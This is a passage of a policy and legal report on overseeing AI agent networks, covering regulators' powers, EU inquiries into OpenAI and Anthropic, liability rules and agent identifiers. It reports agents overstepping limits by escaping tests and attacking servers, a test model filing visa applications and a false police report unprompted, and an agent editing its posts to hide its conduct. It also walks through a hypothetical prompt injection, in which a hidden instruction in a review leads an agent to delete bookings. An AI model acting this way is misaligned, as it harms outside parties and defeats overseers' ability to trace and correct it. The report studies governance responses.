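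Financial supervisors have strong powers in a single sector. They can inspect banks, demand their records and restrict their business. Since January 2025, EU supervisors have also been able to examine technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. If trading agents caused a feedback loop in prices, a market supervisor would have the data, the authority and long experience with trading halts. But it would have no authority over a volunteer-run tool server, even if banks' agents used it.

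Companies that run agent platforms can act fastest. Moltbook edited one file and changed what thousands of agents did, and a marketplace can suspend an account in seconds. But each company sees only its own platform's traffic, answers mainly to its owners, and may lose business if it stops trading while its rivals stay open.

The organizations that maintain agent protocols have limited control over how they are used. A protocol is a shared format that lets agents and tools from different makers connect. Anthropic created one of the best known, the Model Context Protocol, and handed it to a foundation in 2025. The foundation can revise the protocol, but it doesn't run the servers that use it, so it can't see or block malicious instructions that pass through them.

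| Institution | Mandate over agents | Sight of the network | Power to compel | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models and for agents that a model's own developer sells | Partial, one developer at a time | Records, access to models, restrictions and fines | Any company that offers its models in the EU |
| EU countries' market surveillance authorities | Mainly high-risk systems | Little | Records, inspections, recalls and fines | Through cooperation inside the EU |
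| CAISI at NIST | Testing and guidance | What developers choose to share | None | Voluntary cooperation |
| CISA | Cybersecurity in general | Partial, from reports and partners | Over civilian federal agencies | Voluntary cooperation |
| FTC | Indirect, through consumer harm | After the event, one company at a time | Records, and orders with a court's backing | Foreign companies that harm US consumers |
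| State attorneys general | Consumer harm and state frontier laws | After the event, one company at a time | Records and lawsuits | Companies that do business in the state |
| US Congress | Can create one | Through hearings and subpoenas | Yes, but slowly | Limited |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research | Models in tests, not agents in use | None | Agreements with foreign developers |
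| National cyber response teams | Cyber incidents of any cause | Partial, from victims and partner teams | Varies; many can only advise | Good contacts abroad, but no authority there |
| Financial supervisors | Only within finance | Good within finance | Strong within finance | Joint supervision of large banks |
| Platforms and protocol bodies | Platforms' own terms of use | Platforms see their own traffic; protocol bodies see none | Platforms can suspend accounts | Wherever a platform has users |

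Of the bodies in the table, the AI Office has the best overall result and is the only one with direct legal power over the leading developers' models. Its first cases are therefore the best available test of whether a regulator can deal with incidents like those of 2026.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, two days before the European Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their July incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an association of small technology companies complained of Europe's "silence" about the Hugging Face attack, while researchers and civil society groups urged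 the Commission to use its new powers early.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other covered model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the questions as mostly about safety and copyright, so this first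 round was only partly about escaped agents.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models that escape control. The experts said that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, Bot Mutiny reports.

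The specific inquiries became public on 14 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcement and sent requests. She did not name any company (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

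The French technology site KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European organisations, and how each company had since changed its risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of that report, the Commission had not announced proceedings or found a breach.

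In formal proceedings, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures, restrict the model's availability in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Proceedings would also be politically awkward, because Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July.

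If the Commission opens proceedings in December, about five months will have passed since Hugging Face locked the agents out. That pace is normal for a regulator that has to respect a company's rights of defence. An investigation can still change how developers run their tests, but it is too slow to help a company during an attack.

### Whether the AI Act reaches models under test

The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during testing. According to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased models under research or development. The Act also has a general exemption for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore doesn't cover these incidents and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from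 tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny quotes him at length).

A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

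The official's reading has two problems, although its appeal is obvious, since people outside the laboratory never agreed to take part in the test. First, it makes the law depend partly on luck, because a developer would come under the Act if its agent broke into a company with European customers but not if the agent broke into a purely Australian one. Second, a developer has to assess and reduce risks before it runs a test, and it is hard to see how an escape could create that duty afterwards.

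The Commission could avoid this difficulty by focusing on the earlier failure. According to Bloomberg's sources, it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The recital that mentions serious incidents during development also supports this reading. So does the requirement that developers notify the AI Office while a model is still in training if they expect it to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the whole EU market.

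Scannell's side can reasonably answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that a model the definition leaves out is not a general-purpose model. On this view, "development" covers further work on a model already on the market, and the notification duty is a narrow exception. The Commission needs a court to read the definition in light of the Act's purpose, while the companies need only a literal reading.

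The Commission may have a stronger argument from the facts than from the wording. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. An exemption for the period before release should not protect a test of a released model, even if the model's safeguards were turned off. etailment reports that the Commission has declined to discuss particular models and their availability in the EU, so it is unclear whether the Commission will make this argument. The argument would also not cover the research model, which did most of the damage.

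The Act might also apply because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an agent's attack on a live server may not qualify. The phrase fits the UK institute's tests, which had open internet access, better than OpenAI's, in which agents broke out of a closed environment.

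Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that lists loss of control among the risks developers must address. Punto Informatico regards the signatures as commitments to reduce risks and report incidents. The signatures would make it harder for either company to argue that it had never considered loss of control, but the code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

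Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the courts disagree, the EU's only regulator for the leading developers will have no authority over the stage at which most of the known 2026 incidents occurred unless the EU amends the Act.

### Divided authority inside the EU

Even where the Act clearly applies, several authorities share its enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the most detailed analysis of how well this arrangement works for agents in *Regulating AI Agents*. They conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but suits them poorly, because its drafters assumed that a risk comes from one identifiable product whose behaviour stays much the same after sale.

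Suppose a French software company sells the purchasing agent that buys server hardware, a German manufacturer uses it, and it runs on an American developer's model. The AI Office supervises the model. A national authority would supervise the agent if it were a high-risk system, but buying servers is probably not on the Act's high-risk list, so the authority may have few duties to enforce. If the American developer sold the agent instead of the French company, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. If an EU institution used the agent, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be responsible, according to the Commission press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

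The tools the agent uses may have no supervisor. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies providing tools are often neither model developers nor system providers under the Act, even though the tools determine much of what an agent can do. The operator of the poisoned tool server would fall into this gap. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from such suppliers, and a volunteer project may have no contract with anyone.

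Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, meaning that so many parties contribute to an outcome that none of them fully understands it or answers for it. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body should begin by pooling the information that authorities already collect. This is a modest and sensible proposal. If 60 companies each reported a small leak to their national authority, a central office might notice that all 60 had used the same tool.

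The two levels also respond to incidents differently. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the national authority must take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall. If the incident involves a powerful model, the Commission may act but doesn't have to, and the developer proposes what should happen. When the AI Office needs to use coercion in a country, it depends on that country's authorities.

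### Scarce experts and out-of-date information

An authority with the right powers still needs people who understand agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that had many other tasks. METR employed 30 people to study a single class of risks. The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

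The office has since grown. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 worked on safety, it would have 78 safety staff, still short of 100.

Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues report base salaries for senior technical jobs of $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, and $241,000 to $422,000 or more in the European offices of leading AI companies. They accept that the AI Office can't match the companies. The gap with the British institute is more worrying, because the institute is also a public body and often looks for the same people. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas they found no clear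 plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power it needs.

The AI Office has begun to fill some of these gaps. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments. The Office also no longer has to rely on developers' goodwill for access to models. In May, while it was waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a spokesman told IAPP that it would secure access if needed once its enforcement powers began. These steps won't quickly produce experienced investigators. Even the three specialists who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI needed agents to read most of the evidence.

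Regulators also tend to receive information at the wrong times. The Act relies largely on reports that a developer files before releasing a model, and on periodic updates afterwards. But an agent's behaviour may change whenever its operator gives it a new tool, memory or partner. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an accurate report can therefore miss the most important risks, and they want regulators to be able to see continuously how agents behave in use.

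OpenAI's restart in July shows how quickly a report can become outdated, because one on the rebuilt package server would have been wrong within about a day. But permanent monitoring has drawbacks that Gardhouse and colleagues don't weigh in detail. Records of what agents do contain customers' secrets, and a regulator that collected them all would become an attractive target. Requiring developers to keep these records and hand them over within hours of a request would provide much of the benefit with less danger.

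### The Morris worm as a precedent

Something similar happened on the internet on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread beyond his control. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they were too slow to use, though it stole nothing.

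The worm was a governance crisis by this reference's test because it crossed from one organisation to another, nobody could see or stop all of it, and nobody was formally responsible for responding. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere disassembled the worm and circulated repairs within a couple of days. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they could not receive the repairs by email. A friend of Morris also posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but congestion delayed them until they were of little use.

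The US government responded by setting up a central point of contact. Within weeks DARPA, the defence research agency that had paid for much of the early internet, funded the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had no authority over anyone. It collected reports, found experts, and passed warnings to software makers and network administrators, who listened because the advice was useful. Other countries and companies set up similar teams, and in 1990 several teams founded an international forum, FIRST, to coordinate their work.

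The precedent suggests only that a small body without legal powers can remove much of the confusion in an emergency, and that a government can set one up in weeks. Such a body could have helped in July 2026 by comparing the evidence that Hugging Face and OpenAI each held.

The comparison with the Morris worm fails in several ways. The worm was a fixed program, so one analysis and one set of repairs worked for everyone. An agent can try another method when the first one fails, as the adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues did, so the repair for one victim may not help the next. The internet of 1988 was also small and mostly American, and its administrators often knew one another, whereas many of today's agents belong to competing companies in countries that distrust each other.

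Evidence can also be harder to get than it was in 1988, when anyone with an infected computer had a copy of the worm to study. The best evidence about a modern agent is often its written reasoning, which the developer or operator holds and may not want to share. Unlike the original team, a response team for agents would probably need a legal right to see those records.

### Extending existing regulators

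The quickest option is to make existing regulators responsible for AI agents. They have staff, budgets and powers that courts have tested. They also understand their own sectors. A banking supervisor, for example, knows better than a new AI agency whether a bank can manage without its fraud-detection agent for a day. Many failures will stay within one sector, and the existing supervisor can handle those. The FTC's demands for documents suggest that even an old mandate can be stretched to cover some new problems.

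The case against extending existing regulators' powers is that a failure in an agent network can cross the boundaries between regulators. If the poisoned tool hit a bank, a hospital and an online shop, three authorities would each investigate a separate leak, and each might reasonably think that the tool server was somebody else's responsibility. Governments would also have to spread a small number of experts over many offices. And some actors have no existing regulator, such as a laboratory testing an unreleased model or volunteers who run a tool server.

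Legislators could fill such gaps one at a time, but each new rule would solve a problem already identified, and the incidents of 2026 were mostly of kinds that rule-makers had not anticipated.

### Creating a national lead body

A national lead body would make one office responsible for coordinating the response. This would address the fourth condition for a governance crisis, the lack of a rule on who must act. It would also concentrate scarce experts in one place and give companies a single contact. Staff on duty around the clock could have read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach within minutes.

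A lead body has drawbacks too. It needs legislation, and it may fight with existing regulators over who is in charge or lead them to assume it is dealing with everything. Its mistakes would also be larger. If it wrongly ordered a popular tool server to shut down, it could interrupt work at thousands of companies. Any power to order a halt should therefore expire within days unless a court or another independent authority extends it.

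The lead body could direct the first days of a response and leave investigations and fines to the FTC, the AI Office or a banking supervisor. A national cyber response team is probably the best basis for the lead body, because it already works at night and at weekends and deals with both attacks and malfunctions. It would need specialists in AI models and a legal right to obtain developers' records. This arrangement seems better than relying on existing regulators alone, but the lead body's authority would end at the national border, and an agent may be in one country, its operator in a second and its victim in a third.

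### Coordinating internationally

The UN, the US and China, and proposed new agencies each offer a different kind of coordination. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess published evidence and report once a year. The panel could help countries agree on definitions, including what counts as an incident, and it gives a voice to countries such as India that have been victims but have few leading developers. But an annual report can't help during a three-day attack, and the panel can't demand records or give orders.

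In September 2026, the US government announced a channel to China for AI incidents, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries. A fast, trusted line could prevent a particularly dangerous mistake, in which one government finds a foreign agent in its power grid and assumes the other state attacked deliberately. Hugging Face needed days to learn whose agents had attacked it, and a government might not wait that long to respond. But a two-country channel doesn't help Australia or the EU. The US and China also have reasons to stay silent, since admitting an incident reveals what their models can do and how poorly they control them.

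A new international agency could, in theory, do well on all four questions, with a clear mandate, records from many countries, and common rules for stopping agents. But it would take years to negotiate, and governments rarely let an outside body give orders to their companies. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has operated since 1957, inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual countries and can't order a country to shut down a reactor.

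A narrower treaty could come much sooner. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They adopted it in September, and it came into force in October. A similar treaty for agents could require any government that learns of an intrusion abroad to warn the victim's country within a day or two. A report to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento about an intrusion in Australia would then have to reach Canberra. National response teams already have the contacts to pass it on.

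Such a treaty would still have large gaps, because an agent, unlike a nuclear reactor, may not have a fixed address or an owner that a government knows. Governments also can't pass on a warning if no developer has given them one.

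## Deciding who is liable when many parties contributed

Several parties in an agent network may each contribute to a loss without any of them intending it. Most existing law works best when one person meant to do harm or one company was plainly careless, so some victims will find nobody they can successfully sue.

### A case with four parties

Suppose the agent that buys server hardware visits a website where customers review suppliers. An attacker has posted a review containing a hidden instruction to clear all bookings at a certain freight company before asking for delivery prices. The agent obeys, getting into the company's poorly protected booking system and deleting 3,000 bookings. The company has never dealt with the buyer. It loses $300,000, of which $50,000 is the cost of restoring records and the rest is refunds and lost business.

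The attacker is clearly to blame, but the freight company may never find out who that was. That leaves four parties who might bear the loss:

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | That its models sometimes obey planted text, but nothing about this purchase | The model's training and safeguards | Part of the risk for every customer, though nobody can yet remove it |
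| Operator (the buyer) | The agent's task and permissions, and probably the general risk | Which sites and tools the agent could use, and which actions needed approval | The deletion, by making a person approve destructive actions |
| Review site | That strangers post there, and perhaps that some hide text | What appears on its pages | This attack, by removing invisible text |
| Freight company | Nothing about the agent, but perhaps that its system was weak | Access to its system, and its backups | The break-in, or most of the loss |

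Any of the four could have prevented much of the damage, so it makes sense to ask which of them could have done so at the lowest cost. That was probably the operator, because an approval step costs little. But if the same review had fooled 1,000 operators' agents, improving the model once might have cost less than adding 1,000 approval steps.

### Why anti-hacking law rarely fits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can use it, and some victims can sue under it for compensation. Fischer and Presta explain that it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. The attacker in the example probably meets that requirement. The operator only wanted servers and the developer only supplied a model, so neither intended to enter the freight company's system.

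Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out, because nobody can identify a clear responsible party. The problem in the Hugging Face case is somewhat different, because OpenAI announced within days that its models were responsible, but nobody has shown that anyone at the company intended the attack.

A more cautious legal commentary on Mondaq describes the Act and similar state laws as potentially relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It says an agent's awareness that it was acting on real systems could affect how investigators judge the operator's supervision, but would not by itself settle legal intent. Intent would be easier to prove if an operator discovered an intrusion and let its agent continue.

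Other crimes raise the same difficulty. According to the Ukrainian outlet inshe.tv, a test model from Anthropic filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department and sent police a false report of a murder, though nobody had told it to. A person who knowingly did this could expect to be prosecuted.

### Negligence and breach of terms

The freight company has a better chance with a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. It would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. One well-known American test, from the judge Learned Hand, treats a precaution as reasonable if

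B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an approval step costs the operator $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $300,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%. It then prevents an average loss of 0.015 × $300,000 = $4,500 a year, so the operator was careless to leave it out. The attacker's crime would not necessarily excuse the operator, because prompt injection is a well-known risk.

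The freight company could still lose much of its claim. Many courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so they might reject the claim for $250,000 in refunds and lost business. The company also needs evidence from the operator and the developer. Mondaq points out that the records are spread among parties with conflicting interests in how others interpret them. Agents can also interfere with evidence. In the UK institute's tests, one agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless.

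Mondaq suggests that companies pick one important agent task and try to reconstruct it from records alone. They should be able to tell what instructions and credentials the agent had, whom it contacted, which actions needed approval, and which records would survive for 90 days. An operator that fails this test may be unable to prove that it was careful.

A claim against the review site would probably fail in the US. Section 230, a federal law, gives online platforms near-total immunity for what their users post (Carson, 2025, *A New Section 230*). A review containing hidden instructions for agents is still a user's post, even though Congress did not have such instructions in mind when it wrote the law.

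Mondaq regards breach of a platform's terms as perhaps the most immediate legal basis for action. GitHub, a code-sharing site, reportedly confirmed that an agent in the UK institute's tests had broken its terms, and suspended the agent's account. In the example, the attacker has broken the review site's terms, and the operator may have too if the site bans automated visitors. But the freight company has no contract with either of them, so although the review site can close accounts, its terms won't help the freight company recover its $300,000.

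### What the EU's product liability law covers

In the EU, some victims will no longer need to prove carelessness when software harms them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused damage. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers three kinds of damage:

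- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so neither the freight company nor Hugging Face could recover anything. If the agent had deleted a private person's photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed. Privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. Most of the known harm in 2026 was to organisations, and much of it was stolen credentials and data, so the directive would have covered very little of it.

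The rules are generous to private victims whose damage is of a kind they cover. A court can find a product defective because of a security weakness, and must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A manufacturer remains liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's negligence can.

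The victim could sue the company that sold the agent, and could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Either could be required to pay the full amount and could then seek a contribution from the other. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant disproves it.

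An operator that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. It could become one by substantially modifying the agent, which might include giving it powerful tools that the seller had not foreseen. But the seller of a general-purpose agent probably expects customers to add tools, so adding them would often not make the operator a manufacturer.

The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a tool is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the tool into a paid product is. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that they never placed a product on the market or put it into service, which would protect many developers whose unreleased models cause harm during tests.

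Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. In June, only Hungary had adopted the necessary law, while ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Delays matter because people generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country passes its own law.

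The rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older agents stay under the previous rules unless a later update changes them substantially. The UK may follow the EU. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI as products, but doesn't expect to finish its report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

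In the EU, too, the freight company must rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill such gaps but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### Italy's new offence and presumption

Italy has gone further than the EU. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, created an offence of failing to take safety measures for AI systems. The offence applies only to systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and only if the failure endangers life, people's safety or the security of the state.

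Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) sets out the penalties. Anyone who omits the required technical safeguards or human oversight faces one to five years in prison, or two to eight if state security was at risk. Anyone who alters a high-risk system faces two to six years, or three to ten if state security was at risk. Omitting safeguards or oversight through gross negligence is also an offence, but the sentence is between a sixth and a third shorter (Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026)). A professional user commits an offence only by intentionally omitting human oversight.

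This difference favours operators. It may reflect the decree's authorising law, which requires criminal liability to take account of how much control a person actually had over the system, according to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026). But an operator often controls an agent's permissions more directly than the developer does.

The offence would not apply to the deleted bookings, because a purchasing agent is probably not high-risk and nobody was in danger. It could apply to a system that controls traffic lights, an example in Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). If a grossly negligent developer left out a safeguard and the lights became dangerous, prosecutors could act before a crash. However, the EU has postponed many of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, so until then it may be hard to say which safeguards the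 offence requires.

Companies can also face fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas" and bans on some activities, according to LavoriPubblici's *Intelligenza artificiale*. Under Italian law a quota is normally worth between about €258 and €1,549, so the largest fine would be about €1.5 million. That is a large sum for a small company but trivial for a leading developer, which would have more to fear from the bans.

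The decree also helps victims who sue for damages. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* lists a presumption of causation among the decree's changes. According to inshe.tv, this presumption holds until the company proves that its system did not cause the harm. The June draft also gave victims access to technical documents and let them claim directly from the defendant's insurer, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *IA, responsabilità civile rafforzata e nuovo reato per i sistemi ad alto*.

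A presumption of this kind would help the freight company if the company could not inspect how the agent works internally. It would not prove that anyone was careless, and it would not divide the loss between the developer and the operator.

### Proposals in the US

inshe.tv reports that US senators want the law to treat "crimes" by AI programs like crimes by people, so that a developer could not escape by arguing that a machine has no intent. This would close the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it could also punish a careful developer for something it could not have prevented. A narrower rule could make it an offence to run an agent recklessly, for example after ignoring evidence that it breaks into other people's systems. The same outlet reports that the advocacy group LASST has filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which may show how far existing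 law reaches.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that Congress require the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and report serious incidents. Following these rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. A government agency could seek civil penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

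In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. Under the draft, a court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft preserved state common law on liability and that the threshold did not absolve companies. His statement appears in a critical post by the blogger thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If he is right, the freight company could still sue for negligence, but it would face the same difficulties as it does now.

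### Whom each rule would make more careful

Under **strict liability**, the operator would pay for damage its agent does to outsiders, even if it had been careful. It would therefore have a reason to spend $2,000 on a precaution that saves $4,500, and might decide that some tasks are too risky to give an agent. A court would not need to judge whether the operator's controls were reasonable. Holding the developer strictly liable would instead encourage it to build safer models and be more cautious about which customers can use them. But a developer can't easily supervise every customer's permissions, and might respond by withdrawing useful products.

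A **safe harbour** would protect companies from liability if they follow a set list of practices. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* that liability for every harmful software error would "kill off software development". He would protect companies that take basic steps, such as using the latest known secure version of an open-source package, and hold the others liable.

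This would make the least careful companies improve, but it would give nobody a reason to do more than the list requires. If the list left out approval for destructive actions, the operator could skip that step and the freight company would bear the loss. Companies may also struggle to prove compliance. Josephine Wolff, who spoke at the same event as Knake, noted how hard it is for companies to keep an inventory of the code they run.

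Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 with a different safe harbour. It would have shielded developers that disclosed how their models work, unless they acted recklessly, and left professionals such as doctors and lawyers responsible for errors in their work (The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*). That responsibility would encourage professionals to check a model's output, but disclosing how a model works doesn't by itself make an agent resist hidden instructions.

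**Joint liability** lets a victim collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then claim shares from the others. It protects the freight company if the operator goes bankrupt, and gives a wealthy developer a reason to insist that its customers use approval steps. But if the developer, operator and review site each paid a third of the loss regardless of fault, the approval step would save the operator only $1,500 a year, less than its $2,000 cost. Dividing the loss according to fault would restore the operator's incentive to use the step.

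Compulsory insurance ensures that at least some money is available to compensate victims. An insurer can charge less for agents with limited permissions, or refuse to cover operators that can't stop their agents. But a fully insured operator has little reason to be careful if its premium doesn't depend on its precautions, so it should pay part of each loss itself.

For damage to outsiders, the best combination is probably strict liability for operators, joint liability for developers whose models contributed, and compulsory insurance. Safe harbours for operators who follow a list of precautions are easier to justify when they protect against penalties than when they protect against compensation claims, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the operator followed the list.

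### When losses come all at once

These rules work less well when many agents share a flaw. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $300,000 loss. The average total loss is $3 million a year. If a shared flaw makes all the operators cause losses at once, the average stays the same, but the insurer faces a single $300 million loss about once in 100 years.

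An insurer that can pay $6 million will almost always have enough if failures are independent, but it needs $300 million if operators share a flaw. If keeping that $300 million available costs 8% a year, the annual cost is $24 million, or $24,000 per operator, which is eight times each operator's average loss. An insurer with only $30 million would be cheaper, but victims would get ten cents for each dollar they lost if a shared flaw caused the losses.

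Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer of the flawed model is strictly liable for the whole $300 million but has assets of only $30 million. If the failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, a safeguard costing $1 million a year would prevent an average annual loss of $3 million. But the developer's own average loss is only 1% of $30 million, or $300,000 a year, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Joint liability helps if another liable party can pay, but it could bankrupt a company that contributed little. A safe harbour would leave the victims with the loss, and if every company followed the same list of safeguards, they might all share its gaps.

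The EU directive doesn't allow countries to cap a manufacturer's liability to injured people, but a victim still can't collect more than the company and its insurer have. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

Under US nuclear law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. AI developers could cover large losses the same way. Contributions would have to depend on each developer's safety record, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones. A pool can also run out, especially if the same flaw hits several members, so a government would have to decide beforehand whether to pay the rest and what to charge developers for that guarantee.

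## Building lasting oversight of agent networks

An insurer must know whose agents cause losses before it can charge careful operators less, and a court needs the same information to decide who pays. In an open network, that information is often impossible to get. Most proposals for lasting oversight therefore start with better records of who runs each agent and what it did. Others add people or software to watch, test or audit agents, and a few would give agent networks institutions of their own.

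### Agent identifiers and revocable credentials

An agent identifier works much like the certificate that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website:

1. An issuer checks who operates the agent.
2. The issuer signs a record of the agent's operator, permissions and expiry date. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
3. The agent presents the record when it deals with another agent, and proves that it holds the matching key.
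4. The other side checks the signature and the expiry date, and asks whether the issuer has revoked the record.

Identifiers mainly address weak attribution. They also help against Sybil attacks, because fifty recommendations from agents with the same operator would count as one.

A company can issue identifiers to its own agents and a marketplace to its members, but the open internet has no trusted issuer. NIST is working on the standards that one would need. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). In a concept paper published that month, it asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an identity should last or end with each task (Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores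 identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). NIST wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*).

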